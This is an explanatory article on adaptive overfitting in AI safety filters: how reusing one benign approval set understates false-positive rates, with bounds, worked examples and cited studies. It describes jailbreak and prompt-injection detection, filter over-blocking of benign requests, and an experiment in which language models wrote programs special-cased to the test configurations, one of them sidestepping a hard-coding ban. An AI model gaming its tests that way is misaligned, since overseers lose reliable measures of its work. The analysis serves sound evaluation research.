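# Overfitting a safety filter to the benign requests used to approve it

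## How a set of harmless requests is used to approve a safety filter

A safety filter, or guardrail, screens requests to an AI system, or the system's answers, and blocks or diverts any it classes as harmful. It can be a classifier, a set of rules or a prompted language model. Filters let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process. Developers therefore test a new version on both kinds of request before they release it. They can keep a fixed set of harmless requests and approve only versions that block very few of them.

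If a developer revises a safety filter many times and tests each revision on the same set of harmless requests, the earlier results shape the later revisions. The filter can then come to allow those particular requests while still blocking just as many harmless requests in real use. Machine-learning researchers call this adaptive overfitting. A set can also mislead without being reused, if it never resembled real traffic. Even a single test on fresh requests establishes less than one might expect.

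### What a filter does

A safety filter can read the user's request before the main model answers it, the answer before it reaches the user, or both. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* calls filters on requests input guards and filters on answers output guards. Many filters are small models that developers train on labelled examples, and some are general-purpose language models with a written policy in the prompt. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) instead describes a filter that uses rules to screen plans for editing genomes.

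The filter returns a verdict, and the operator decides what to do with it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a filter on one of its Claude models declines a request, the application receives a normal response marked "refusal", with the policy area named. An operator can also divert the request, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and sent requests that the filters caught to a less capable model. The company had tuned those filters cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests; they fired in under 5% of sessions.

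Behind the verdict there is usually a score. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a filter that reads the internal activations of the model it protects, computes a probability for each category of harm, and flags the text when one of those probabilities reaches its threshold. The threshold is the score at or above which a filter blocks. It fixes two rates at once:

- the detection rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks
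- the false-positive rate, which is the share of benign requests that it blocks, a benign request being one that the filter is not meant to block

Raising a filter's threshold lowers both its detection rate and its false positive rate. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off for detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data the model processes. At a threshold of 0.5, an existing detector called PromptGuard caught 22.82% of attacks and flagged 2.91% of benign inputs. At 0.99988, it caught 12.81% of attacks and flagged 1.03% of benign inputs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, PromptGuard caught only 9.4% of attacks, while a detector that the same team trained on its own data caught 65.3%. Developers keep revising their filters because changing the threshold only selects a point on a filter's existing trade-off curve.

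### Three kinds of data and one approval round

Training data are the labelled examples from which a filter learns. Validation data are examples that the developer holds back from training in order to compare versions and set the threshold; the PGuard team calibrated its thresholds this way. The approval set is a fixed set of benign requests that serves a single decision at the end, whether to accept this version. (A rule set or a prompted model has no training data in the strict sense. The examples its author had in view while writing play that part.)

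The validation data used to set a filter's threshold cannot also be used to approve the filter. If a developer picks the threshold that flags 1% of some benign prompts, the filter will flag 1% of those prompts however good or bad it is. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied filters with this kind of 1% threshold. They split their benign prompts into one part to set the threshold and another to test it, and repeated the split 1,000 times.

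An approval round starts when the developer submits one version of the filter, called the candidate. The candidate is run on a collection of harmful requests, which gives a measured detection rate, and on the approval set, which gives a measured false-positive rate. The approval gate is the rule for passing or failing the candidate based on these two rates. Suppose the gate requires at least 90% detection and allows the candidate to block at most 0.5% of the approval set, or five requests out of 1,000. A candidate that catches 93% of the harmful requests and blocks four benign ones passes, while one that catches 97% and blocks eight fails. The developer then revises the failed candidate, knowing at least that it failed and perhaps also how many benign requests it blocked and which ones.

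Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the revision of a deployed filter that had blocked almost all biology queries when Fable 5 launched. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the new rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version let more benign requests through while still firing on harmful and dual-use research content. In the company's testing, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic deliberately kept a margin, so the filter still blocks some requests that are very likely benign.

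### Why the permitted rate is so low

If a filter receives ten million benign requests a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means it wrongly blocks 10,000 of them. If the same traffic includes 1,000 harmful requests and the filter catches 90% of them, it makes only 900 correct blocks. Jacob and colleagues call this the base-rate problem, which is why they judged detectors at false-positive rates as low as 0.1%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also warns that even modest false-positive rates can make a filter unusable, because benign prompts often dominate real traffic.

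Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from written rules, had a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this rate and the extra computation limited their deployment. The next generation refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of live traffic, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. On ten million harmless requests a day, those rates would come to 38,000 and 5,000 refusals.

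### What one honest test can show

Rates this low ask a lot of a test set. The measured rate is the share of the set that the filter blocks, and the true rate, p, is the share it would block over the whole population from which the set comes. Suppose the n requests in the set are independent random draws from that population, and nothing about them influenced the filter. The number of blocks, K, then follows a binomial distribution:

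P(K = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of n. The chance of no blocks at all is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest true block rate consistent with no blocks at 95% confidence. This is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For n = 1,000 it gives 0.3%, so a filter that blocks nothing in the set could still be blocking 30,000 of those ten million requests a day.

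Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same arithmetic to tests for harmful answers. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a harmful answer, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

A gate that tolerates a few blocks leaves more uncertainty about the true block rate. A filter that blocks 5 of 1,000 requests just meets the 0.5% limit, but the upper 95% bound on its true rate is about 1.05%. A filter with a true rate of 1%, twice the limit, passes about one time in fifteen, while one with a true rate of 0.4%, which should pass, fails about one time in five. These errors occur even on a set of requests that has never been used before.

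Approval can also depend on whether the gate uses the measured refusal rate or its upper bound. BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans, so it meets a 1% target by the measured rate but narrowly misses it by the upper bound, which is 1.03%. Ali and colleagues reported both, and their software also checks the bound against a looser limit of 3%. They also pointed out that 280 of the 288 plans came from a single template with only the gene name changed, and that the whole set came from three templates. If the three templates are the independent units, the upper bound rises to 63.2%. The rule of three assumes independent requests, so a set with many near-copies provides much less evidence than its size suggests.

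A small set also measures the false-positive rate coarsely, because a set of n items can only produce rates that are multiples of 1/n. In a separate test of a classifier for protein sequences, Ali and colleagues aimed for a 1% false-positive rate on 362 benign sequences, where each blocked sequence adds 0.276 percentage points. Three blocks give 0.829% and four give 1.105%. They chose four because it was nearest to the target, and the choice hardly affected detection (0.72, against 0.7095 with three blocks). With a target of 0.1%, though, the classifier could pass on the same set only by blocking none of the sequences.

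### What public benign sets contain, and how large they are

Some public sets record ordinary use. WildChat, LMSYS-Chat and ShareGPT contain conversations with chatbots, and Alpaca contains everyday instructions. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) also included Enron emails among the benign sources in a test of attack detectors. ToxicChat contains real prompts to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic.

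Other sets collect harmless requests that sound dangerous. The best known is *XSTest* (2023), which has 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types, and 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, it pairs "kill a Python process" with "kill a person." Researchers still use it. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its filter had a false-positive rate of 4.00% on XSTest, or ten prompts. OR-Bench serves the same purpose, and *PIDS-Bench* (2026) does so for prompt-injection detectors, with 872 difficult benign prompts from outside sources. The prompts its detectors wrongly flagged contained security vocabulary but no attack. They often received near-certain scores, so a threshold high enough to let them through would also have missed more attacks.

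The share of harmless requests a filter blocks depends a lot on which set is used. Variants of the PGuard filter blocked an average of 3.69% to 5.05% of ordinary text queries from Alpaca and WildChat. On XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain harmless prompts that sound dangerous, one variant averaged 6.12% and the others 13.63% to 15.35%. The gap was smaller in *HE-Guardrail* (2026), where Llama Guard, a widely used filter from Meta, blocked 11 of 805 ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval (1.37%) and 22 of 1,000 from OR-Bench (2.20%). A developer who pools the two kinds of prompt gets a figure that depends on the mix. Dangerous-sounding prompts are good at exposing a filter's mistakes, but the block rate on them differs from the rate users encounter in ordinary use.

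Most of the benign sets in recent evaluations are small. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.42%, or one of 238 benign items blocked, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) used about 1,000 ShareGPT conversations. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) used a much larger set, 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, to set its thresholds. The last two columns below are calculated only from the size of each set.

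| Benign set | Items | One block adds | Upper 95% bound after zero blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign items in *COGNIT-Guard* | 238 | 0.42% | 1.25% |
| Safe prompts in *XSTest* | 250 | 0.40% | 1.19% |
| AlpacaEval prompts in *HE-Guardrail* | 805 | 0.12% | 0.37% |
| Difficult benign prompts in *PIDS-Bench* | 872 | 0.11% | 0.34% |
| OR-Bench prompts in *HE-Guardrail* | 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Non-toxic ToxicChat prompts in the comparison by Artificial Analysis | about 4,700 | 0.02% | 0.06% |
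| WildChat messages in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The bounds hold only for requests drawn at random from the traffic in question, and XSTest's sentences were written by hand rather than sampled. Even with random sampling, a clean result would need about 6,000 requests to support the 0.05% that Anthropic measured on live traffic. Only the WildChat pool is that large.

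## How repeated approval rounds make the false-positive rate look too low

The rule of three holds for a single test of a filter that nobody has fitted to the test set. In practice, a candidate often fails, and the developer revises it and tests it again on the same 1,000 requests. After enough rounds, some version passes. Its measured false-positive rate looks like the result of a single test but is usually too low. Part of the error is luck, which would occur with new requests too. The rest comes from fitting the filter to these requests.

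### The approval loop

Suppose again that the gate requires at least 90% detection and allows at most five blocks in 1,000 benign requests. The first candidate does not depend on the approval set, so the usual confidence bounds are valid. From the second round on, the candidate depends partly on how its predecessor did on these 1,000 requests. A different random draw of requests would have led to a different candidate, so the binomial formula no longer applies.

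*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind that Uber's engineers ran on a filter that keeps customer-facing agents to their intended tasks. They gave a language model a list of allowed intents, read the messages that the filter had wrongly blocked or let through, reworded the list, and scored the new version on the same benchmark. One such pass raised the detection of out-of-scope messages from 83.3% to 93.5%, while the share of legitimate messages blocked stayed near 3.7%. Because the engineers reworded the list using the filter's errors on that benchmark, those figures alone can't distinguish a better list from one fitted to the benchmark. The gain in accuracy persisted when they also tested on held-out splits.

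Automation is also reducing the time and effort that rounds take. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system at the security company Sangfor that writes training data for a newly found threat, retrains the filter and tests it. If the new version falls short of its target, the system generates more data. Adapting to a new threat takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human effort, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. A team that can run more rounds will test more candidates against any approval set it keeps fixed.

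### Three sources of error

Repeated rounds can make a filter look better than it is in three ways:

- Choosing the best of several candidates. If a developer tests many filters and keeps the one with the fewest blocks, the winner probably owes part of its low count to luck. Its measured rate then understates its true rate.
- Testing many times. A filter that blocks too much has a small chance of passing on any one try. Over many tries, the chance that some such filter passes becomes large.
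- Shaping candidates by earlier results on the set. This adaptive reuse causes adaptive overfitting, in which the filter improves more on these requests than on others from the same traffic.

Luck can make the chosen filter's false-positive rate look too low even when the developer writes down every candidate before testing any of them. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) reports the share of benign prompts flagged by each of 48 combinations of system prompts and classifier settings in a grid search. A developer who picks the best combination from such a grid has selected among 48 candidates, even though none was designed in response to another's result.

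*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) notes that correcting for multiple tests on the same test set, or holdout, is easy when the analyst knows all the hypotheses and none of them depends on the holdout. The correction no longer applies once earlier results influence which hypotheses come next. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, also by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, explains why. A developer who tested 20 candidate filters would have tested different ones if the early results had come out differently. A valid correction has to cover all the candidates that could have been tested, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

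Drawing a new approval set for every round removes adaptive overfitting, because the new requests are independent of the candidate filter even if the developer used the old ones to adjust it. Each test, taken alone, then gives an unbiased estimate of the false-positive rate. But an over-blocking filter still gets many chances to pass, and the version that finally passes still tends to have blocked fewer benign requests in its test than its true rate would predict. To get an unbiased rate, the developer has to measure the approved filter again on requests not used to approve it.

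Testing each round on new requests also takes many of them, because the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the candidate filters are fixed in advance, one set can test them all, and its size has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

### Twenty tries at the gate

A filter with a true false-positive rate of 1%, twice the limit, has a 6.6% chance of passing the gate on a single try. If the developer submits 20 such filters and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.934^20, or about 25%, so at least one passes about 75% of the time. With 48 such filters, the chance that at least one passes is 96%. These chances are the same whether the filters share one approval set or each gets a new one, since no filter depends on another's result.

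Both the approval decision and the reported false-positive rate are wrong. Approved filters block an average of 4.4 of the 1,000 benign test requests, a measured rate of 0.44%, but their true rate is 1%.

The developer can reduce this risk by lowering the limit from five blocks to two, which cuts the chance that any of the 20 filters passes to about 5%. But a good filter, with a true rate of 0.4%, would then pass less than one time in four, down from about four times in five. To reduce the risk without rejecting so many good filters, the developer needs a larger set of benign requests.

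The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the candidates pass or fail independently. Rewording one rule changes the verdict on only a few requests, so successive candidates mostly block the same ones. If all 20 candidates were copies of one filter, the chance that at least one passed would be 7%, the same as for a single candidate.

In an intermediate case, if 80% of each filter's blocks fall on requests that all 20 filters block and the other 20% are independent, the chance that at least one filter passes is about 18.5%. In roughly four out of five draws, the approval set contains more than five of the requests that every filter blocks, so none of the filters can pass.

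In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They counted two models as agreeing on an image when both got it right or both got it wrong. Pairs agreed on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected from independent errors. They also proved that this similarity allows more tests on one set at the same level of confidence.

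Raw agreement is a poor measure of how similar two safety filters are. Two filters that each independently block a random 1% of benign requests will agree on about 98% of them, because both allow nearly everything. The overlap between the requests they block is a better measure.

When similar candidates are tested on the same items, chance also tends to push their scores in the same direction. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports tests of five versions of a safety classifier that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. To pass, a version had to reach a minimum detection rate and stay under an over-blocking limit. On a small test set with 253 benign items, the five versions blocked between 4.7% and 5.5% of them, and four passed. On a larger set with 2,247 benign items, the same five blocked between 6.5% and 8.5%, and four failed for over-blocking. Chance alone could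 plausibly explain the gap, since a true rate of 7.5% would mean about 19 blocks in the small set, and the versions made 12 to 14. The agreement among the five on the small set added little evidence that the true rate was low, because they were near-copies tested on the same items.

### Writing exceptions for the blocked requests

Luck accounts for everything so far. Adaptation can produce a larger error in a single round.

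Suppose a filter's true false-positive rate is 2%, and it blocks 20 of the 1,000 requests in the approval set. The gate returns the text of those 20. The developer reads them, finds each one harmless, and writes an exception for it, such as a new rule, an example in the filter's prompt or an addition to the training data. On the next run the filter blocks nothing in the approval set, so its measured rate is zero. The rule of three would then put the true rate at no more than 0.3%.

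How far the true rate has fallen depends on how well the exceptions generalise. The 20 requests are a sample of the 2% of benign traffic that the old filter blocked. If the exceptions cover a quarter of that traffic, the new filter still blocks the other three quarters, and its true rate is 1.5%, five times the apparent upper bound of 0.3%. On ten million benign requests a day, the filter would block 150,000, while the developer would expect at most 30,000.

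| Share of the wrongly blocked traffic that the exceptions cover | Measured rate on the approval set | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact wording only) | 0% | 2.0% |
| A quarter | 0% | 1.5% |
| Three quarters | 0% | 0.5% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

The approval set gives the same result in every row, so we can no longer use it to tell a real repair from a list of memorised sentences. We could use a new random sample of 1,000 benign requests instead. If the true false-positive rate were 1.5%, the filter would block about 15 of them, and the chance of it blocking five or fewer would be about 0.3%.

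The revision in this example may well be worth making, because it lowered the true false-positive rate from 2% to 1.5%. On the same traffic, the filter now wrongly blocks 50,000 fewer user requests a day. Reading wrongly blocked requests is one of the best ways to find out what is wrong with a filter, but it is a mistake to use the same requests afterwards as evidence of how well the repair worked.

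If the approval set was not a fair sample of real traffic to begin with, that adds a separate error.

### Maximising detection under a cap

Developers usually want the filter that catches the most harmful requests while satisfying the cap on false positives, rather than the one with the fewest false blocks. This makes selection errors worse, because detection and false positives usually rise together. A candidate that blocks too many benign requests has an advantage in detection, and it is rejected only if it happens to exceed the cap on the approval set.

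Suppose a developer has ten cautious filters and ten aggressive ones, again with independent errors. The cautious filters have a true false-positive rate of 0.4% and catch 90% of harmful requests. The aggressive ones have a true rate of 1% and catch 95%. Both kinds meet the detection requirement, so only the five-block limit can distinguish them.

An aggressive filter meets that limit only about 7% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 50%. Whenever one does, it has the highest detection rate and is chosen, so about half of all such searches end with a filter whose true false-positive rate is double the limit. If the developer instead chose the filter that blocked the fewest requests, an aggressive one would be chosen in fewer than 1% of searches.

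The two rules use the same candidates and the same approval set. Under the capped rule, a measured false-positive rate of 0.5% is as good as one of 0.1%, so a developer has every reason to go right up to the limit. Some filters near the limit got there by luck, and these tend to have the highest detection rates.

Tuning the threshold on the approval set also makes the false-positive rate look too low. If the set happens to contain few of the benign requests that this filter scores as suspicious, the developer can lower the threshold too far and catch more harmful requests while the measured rate stays within the cap.

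### How much each kind of feedback reveals

A developer can adapt to the approval set only through the information the gate returns, so limiting that information limits overfitting. Dwork and colleagues give a simple counting argument in their paper on holdout reuse. Suppose k bits are enough to record all the results so far. Then there are at most 2^k possible records, and a developer with a fixed way of responding can arrive at no more than 2^k next candidates. One could list all of these candidates before drawing the approval set. If each has at most a probability β of looking much better than it is, the chance that the developer ends up with such a candidate is at most 2^k × β.

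Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, turn this kind of argument into a bound for repeated rounds. Their subject is a program that automatically revises the prompts and tools around an AI agent, but the mathematics applies to any yes-or-no error, such as blocking a benign request. They assume that the test items are independent draws from the population, that the feedback can take only finitely many values, and that everything else the optimiser uses is independent of the test items. For n items and T rounds of feedback, the average amount by which the measured rate of the chosen version understates its true rate is at most

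√((ln F + ln(T + 1)) / (2n))

Here F is the number of possible sequences of feedback over all the rounds, and T + 1 is the number of versions the developer can choose from at the end. The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the candidates are or how clever the developer is.

The table applies the bound to an approval set of 1,000 requests and 20 rounds.

| Feedback after each round | Most it can reveal in one round | Bound on the average understatement after 20 rounds |
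|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 3.9 percentage points |
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | 9.2 percentage points |
| Number of blocked requests | about 10 bits | 26.6 percentage points |
| Which requests were blocked | 1,000 bits | none (the formula exceeds 100) |
| Full text of the requests | far more | none |

Even with no feedback, the bound is above zero because the developer still chooses the best of 21 versions at the end. Wang and colleagues also consider a list of the items whose outcome changed since the last version. Each item can be newly right, newly wrong or unchanged, so for 1,000 items the list can contain up to 1,585 bits of information.

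These bounds help rank kinds of feedback, but they are nearly useless for predicting the error of a particular filter because they cover the worst case for any error rate between 0 and 100%. Approval gates work with rates below 1%, where chance variation is much smaller. A developer would need about 338,000 requests to lower the pass-or-fail bound to half a percentage point over 20 rounds.

The feedback also usually conveys less information than the maximum. For a filter with a true rate of 1%, nearly all counts fall between about 3 and 17, so the count conveys about 3.7 bits rather than the maximum of 10. This filter will probably fail the gate, so the pass-or-fail answer conveys only about 0.35 bits on average. Learning which 20 of the 1,000 requests a filter blocked conveys about 138 bits, if all sets of 20 were equally likely beforehand. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version of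 their bound that uses these average amounts.

A bit count doesn't measure how easily a developer can use the information. A list of item numbers shows which benign requests the filter blocked, but the developer has to work out by trial and error what those requests have in common. A developer who can read the requests can write an exception directly. Wang and colleagues gave their optimiser the identifiers of some test items, but not their content, to limit overfitting.

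### How fast small leaks add up

A developer learns little from a single yes-or-no answer, but can learn more by combining many of them. *Guilt Free Data Reuse* demonstrates this with an experiment on pure noise. Each data point had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training data, and kept only those whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the holdout. A classifier that combined 500 of the selected attributes had a reported accuracy of over 63% on the holdout, because each attribute was slightly correlated with the labels by chance and the classifier combined these correlations.

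According to Mania and colleagues, the largest error in ordinary repeated testing, where k models are chosen independently of n test items, is of the order √(ln k / n). It can reach the order √(k / n) when the models are combined according to their results. Increasing k from 20 to 2,000 multiplies the first quantity by about 1.6 and the second by 10.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proves that one-bit comparisons are enough to reach the faster rate. The paper's experiments concern programs for graphics chips, but the proof is general. It rests on these assumptions:

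- The N test items are independent draws from the population.
- The population divides into m equally common groups, where m is even and no more than N/4.
- For any choice of groups, there is a candidate that scores higher by an amount σ in some of them, lower by σ in others, and the same as a reference candidate in the rest.
- The developer can ask which of two candidates has the higher measured score.

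The developer arranges the groups in pairs. For each pair, the developer tests a candidate that does better in one group and worse in the other. The answer reveals which of the two groups happens to have more items in the test set. The final candidate does better in the over-represented group of every pair and worse in its partner. Over the whole population the gains and losses cancel exactly, so the true score has not changed. The measured score, however, is too high by an average of at least

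(σ / 8) × √(m / N)

The pairing trick takes one comparison per pair, or k = m/2 bits, so the inflation grows like √(k / N). In Gallego's simulations, the inflation was about 4.4 times as large as the guaranteed minimum. The paper also gives an upper bound that grows at the same rate. With probability at least 1 − β, the measured score of the final candidate exceeds its true score by at most B × √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N)), where B is the range of possible scores. No strategy can therefore inflate the score more than the pairing trick does, apart from constant factors.

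Safety filters fit the third assumption only loosely. A filter either blocks a request or allows it, and if it blocks 1% of the benign requests in a group, its false-positive rate there can fall by at most 1 percentage point. But the same trick works at realistic rates. Suppose 20 rare topics each make up 0.1% of harmless requests. The topics form ten pairs, and the filter has to block one topic from each pair to keep its detection rate. The true false-positive rate is 1% whichever topics the developer picks.

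For each pair, the developer tries both options and learns only which one blocks fewer requests in the approval set. After ten comparisons, the final filter blocks 4.8 of the 1,000 requests on average. It stays within the five-block limit about 66% of the time, compared with about 7% for a filter with randomly chosen topics. The developer has received only ten bits of information about the approval set, yet the filter's measured false-positive rate is now half its true rate. This can happen without the developer intending it, because keeping whichever version blocks fewer harmless requests is ordinary good practice.

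The comparisons in this example give more information than the gate's verdict would, because most of the intermediate versions would fail. Methods that deliberately return less information are based on this difference.

Gallego also finds that the inflation is small when a program can only react to individual configurations by name and each configuration is unlikely, because few of its guesses match anything in the test set. Rules that cover a range of configurations don't have this limit. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, sorting the values into a few broad bins produced over 40 times as much inflation as naming single values. Requests in ordinary language are mostly unique, so a developer could hardly guess their exact wording, but rules about topics or phrasing work like the broad bins. A developer who receives the text of the blocked requests doesn't have to guess their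 wording.

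## What an overfitted filter has learned

A filter can fit the approval set more or less closely depending on which part the developer changes. A threshold is a single number, while a list of exceptions can have an entry for every blocked request, and fine-tuning adjusts millions of weights. A reviewer can also find what the developer has fitted more easily in some parts than in others.

### The threshold

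Suppose the developer changes only the threshold, and lowers it as far as possible while the filter still blocks just five of the 1,000 requests in the approval set. The threshold then sits just above the sixth-highest score, and depends on the approval set only through that score. If the requests are independent and no two scores are equal, the true false-positive rate averages 6/1,001, or about 0.6%, compared with the measured 0.5%. The true rate exceeds 1.05% only about one time in twenty.

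A fitted threshold therefore carries over fairly well to new requests from the same traffic, but it can't fix a filter that gives harmless requests high scores. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) tested one detector at two thresholds in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*. The first threshold gave the best overall score on validation data. With it, the detector caught every attack in a set from NVIDIA but blocked 27.1% of NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. The second was chosen to keep false positives on NotInject low. With it, the detector blocked only 1.8% of the harmless prompts but caught just 12.4% of the attacks.

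A reviewer can learn more about overfitting from the scores just below a filter's threshold than from the threshold itself. If many requests in the approval set score just under it, a slightly different sample would have produced more blocks. An odd-looking threshold is not in itself a sign of overfitting. In *PIDS-Bench*, five copies of one detector, trained with different random seeds, had thresholds between 0.01 and 0.904 but similar error rates.

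### A few settings

Perry Abdulkadir's *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* treats the choice of safety settings as a search problem. Abdulkadir kept the main model fixed and varied four paragraphs of safety instructions, each on or off, and a content filter with three modes. That gives 16 × 3 = 48 combinations. Abdulkadir tested each one on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and 50 benign prompts.

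Optuna, a standard optimisation program, then searched the same 48 combinations in 24 trials. Each trial used 10 prompts of each kind, so a single benign prompt changed the measured rate by 10 percentage points. Abdulkadir re-scored the best five combinations on the full sets of 50, which the grid search had already used. Optuna matched the best grid results in about an eighth of the time, which is evidence that the search is efficient. However, the paper reports no test on prompts that neither search had used, so it is unclear whether the chosen settings work as well on other prompts.

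The benign figure in this study is the share of benign prompts whose final answers were judged harmful by the same classifier that did the filtering. It isn't a false-positive rate either, because a filter that refused every benign prompt would probably score close to zero.

With 50 prompts, a combination can easily look best by chance. One combination scored 16% on the benign prompts, or eight out of 50. Switching off one of its paragraphs raised the figure to 30%, and switching on another raised it to 22%. A reviewer who has the results for every combination can compare the winner with those that differ from it by one paragraph. If they do much worse for no clear reason, the winner's lead may well be luck.

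The choice of one combination from 48 can contain at most log₂ 48, or about 5.6, bits of information about the prompts. This limit applies even though Optuna uses earlier results to pick each trial, because the 48 combinations were fixed before the search began. A statistical correction for 48 candidates therefore covers any search among them.

### Exceptions in rules and prompts

Written exceptions can encode much more about the benign requests, because the developer can add one for every request that was blocked. In a rule set, an exception is a pattern or a topic. A judge model is a language model that reads each request and gives a verdict, and its exceptions are sentences or examples in its prompt. An exact pattern fixes only the request it was written for. A sentence in a prompt usually affects more requests, because the model also applies it to ones that seem similar, but the developer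 can't tell how widely it will apply just by reading it.

Exceptions are the easiest fitted part of a filter to inspect. A reviewer can look for names, phrases and topics that appear in both the exceptions and the approval set, and can switch the exceptions off to see which verdicts change. In the earlier example, the old filter would block about 20 of another 1,000 requests from the same traffic. If the exceptions clear only five of those, they probably cover about a quarter of the wrongly blocked traffic.

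### Special cases in automatically written programs

Gallego's experiment with programs for graphics chips shows how such special cases arise unintentionally. It did not involve safety filters. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) tried to speed up 22 small programs. In each round, a model received the task description, the best program so far and detailed results from the previous attempt, and wrote a new version. That version replaced the best one only if it scored higher on three test configurations, such as particular input sizes. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program on a held-out configuration, which had not been used for scoring.

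Of the 53 programs that became at least 5% faster on the test configurations, 16 (30%) failed to carry the gain over to the held-out one. Gallego sorted the failures by cause:

- Nine programs were tuned to the particular configurations tested. One had a fast path for problems of degree 2, the only degree in the tests. It ran 8.14 times as fast as the original program there, but at only 0.90 times the original speed on the held-out problem, which had degree 3.
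- Two gave wrong results on a path that the tests never ran.
- Three used a method that happened to suit the sizes or the distribution of the test data.
- Two were real improvements, but the held-out configuration left no room for a speed-up because the hardware was already at its limit.

The descriptions of three tasks mistakenly revealed the held-out configuration. Four of the winning programs contained code written for it, and they passed the held-out test. Gallego then reran these tasks with all three models, with and without the disclosure. Hiding the configuration eliminated all four special cases that the disclosure had prompted. The number of programs that passed barely changed, from 7 of 9 to 8 of 9, because most of them worked on the held-out configuration anyway. But in a task where that configuration needed different arithmetic, GPT-5.5's program fell from 2.31 times the original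 speed to 0.68 times.

Much of this applies to filters, which are developed in the same loop. A version survives if its measured result improves, and detailed feedback shapes the next one. A branch for one configuration is like an exception for one request, and a reviewer can search the text for either. Bans on special cases are easy to get around. The instructions for the degree-2 task forbade hard-coding configuration values, so the program read the value as it ran and then branched on it. Similarly, a developer who isn't allowed to copy approval requests into a filter can still paraphrase them.

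Hiding the approval requests should help with filters too, but only if the developer can't guess them. One program in Gallego's experiment kept a special case for the hidden configuration because that configuration was a well-known standard size. A developer who expects an approval set to resemble XSTest can likewise write exceptions for XSTest's published prompts.

The 30% failure rate does not apply to filters. Gallego chose held-out configurations that differed from the tested ones, so the failures reflect both overfitting and a change of conditions. A fresh benign sample, by contrast, comes from the same traffic as the approval set. The programs could also read their exact configuration and had only three to handle, whereas most requests to a filter are unique.

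### Rule sets that rewrite themselves

Some recent defences write new rules after each failure but differ in what they check before keeping one. The system in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) stores a rule whenever a jailbreak succeeds. The rule describes the form of the attack, such as nested role-play, so that it also covers attacks on other topics. Before saving the rule, the system removes near-duplicates and limits each type of attack to four rules, but it doesn't test the rule on benign requests.

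With no stored rules, the system refused 9 of the safe prompts in XSTest (3.6%). After it had learned from four families of attack, it refused 24 (9.6%). The stored rules contributed to this increase. Hu and Hooi attribute it to the classifier that labels incoming requests, which mistook phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks, rather than to the growing memory, but those mistakes would have triggered no rule if the memory had been empty.

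*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes a system that relies partly on the rule-writing model's judgement. The model is instructed to consider whether a new rule would match a benign task and, if so, to narrow it. It must also avoid rules based on the benchmark's working folders, because benign tasks use them too. This should prevent rules that merely detect the test environment. Neither instruction measures how many benign requests a rule blocks.

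*Enmo Safety* (Khan, K. S. and colleagues, 2026) does measure this. Its system surrounds a chat model with rules and safety instructions. In each round, another language model reads up to eight failures and proposes one change. The system tests the change on separate prompts, called the dev split, and keeps it only if harmful answers and benign refusals both stay within set limits and at least one of them falls. It also rejects proposals that plainly weaken safety, such as an instruction to "always comply". These checks rejected nine of the eleven distinct changes proposed. The two that passed were instructions to refuse less.

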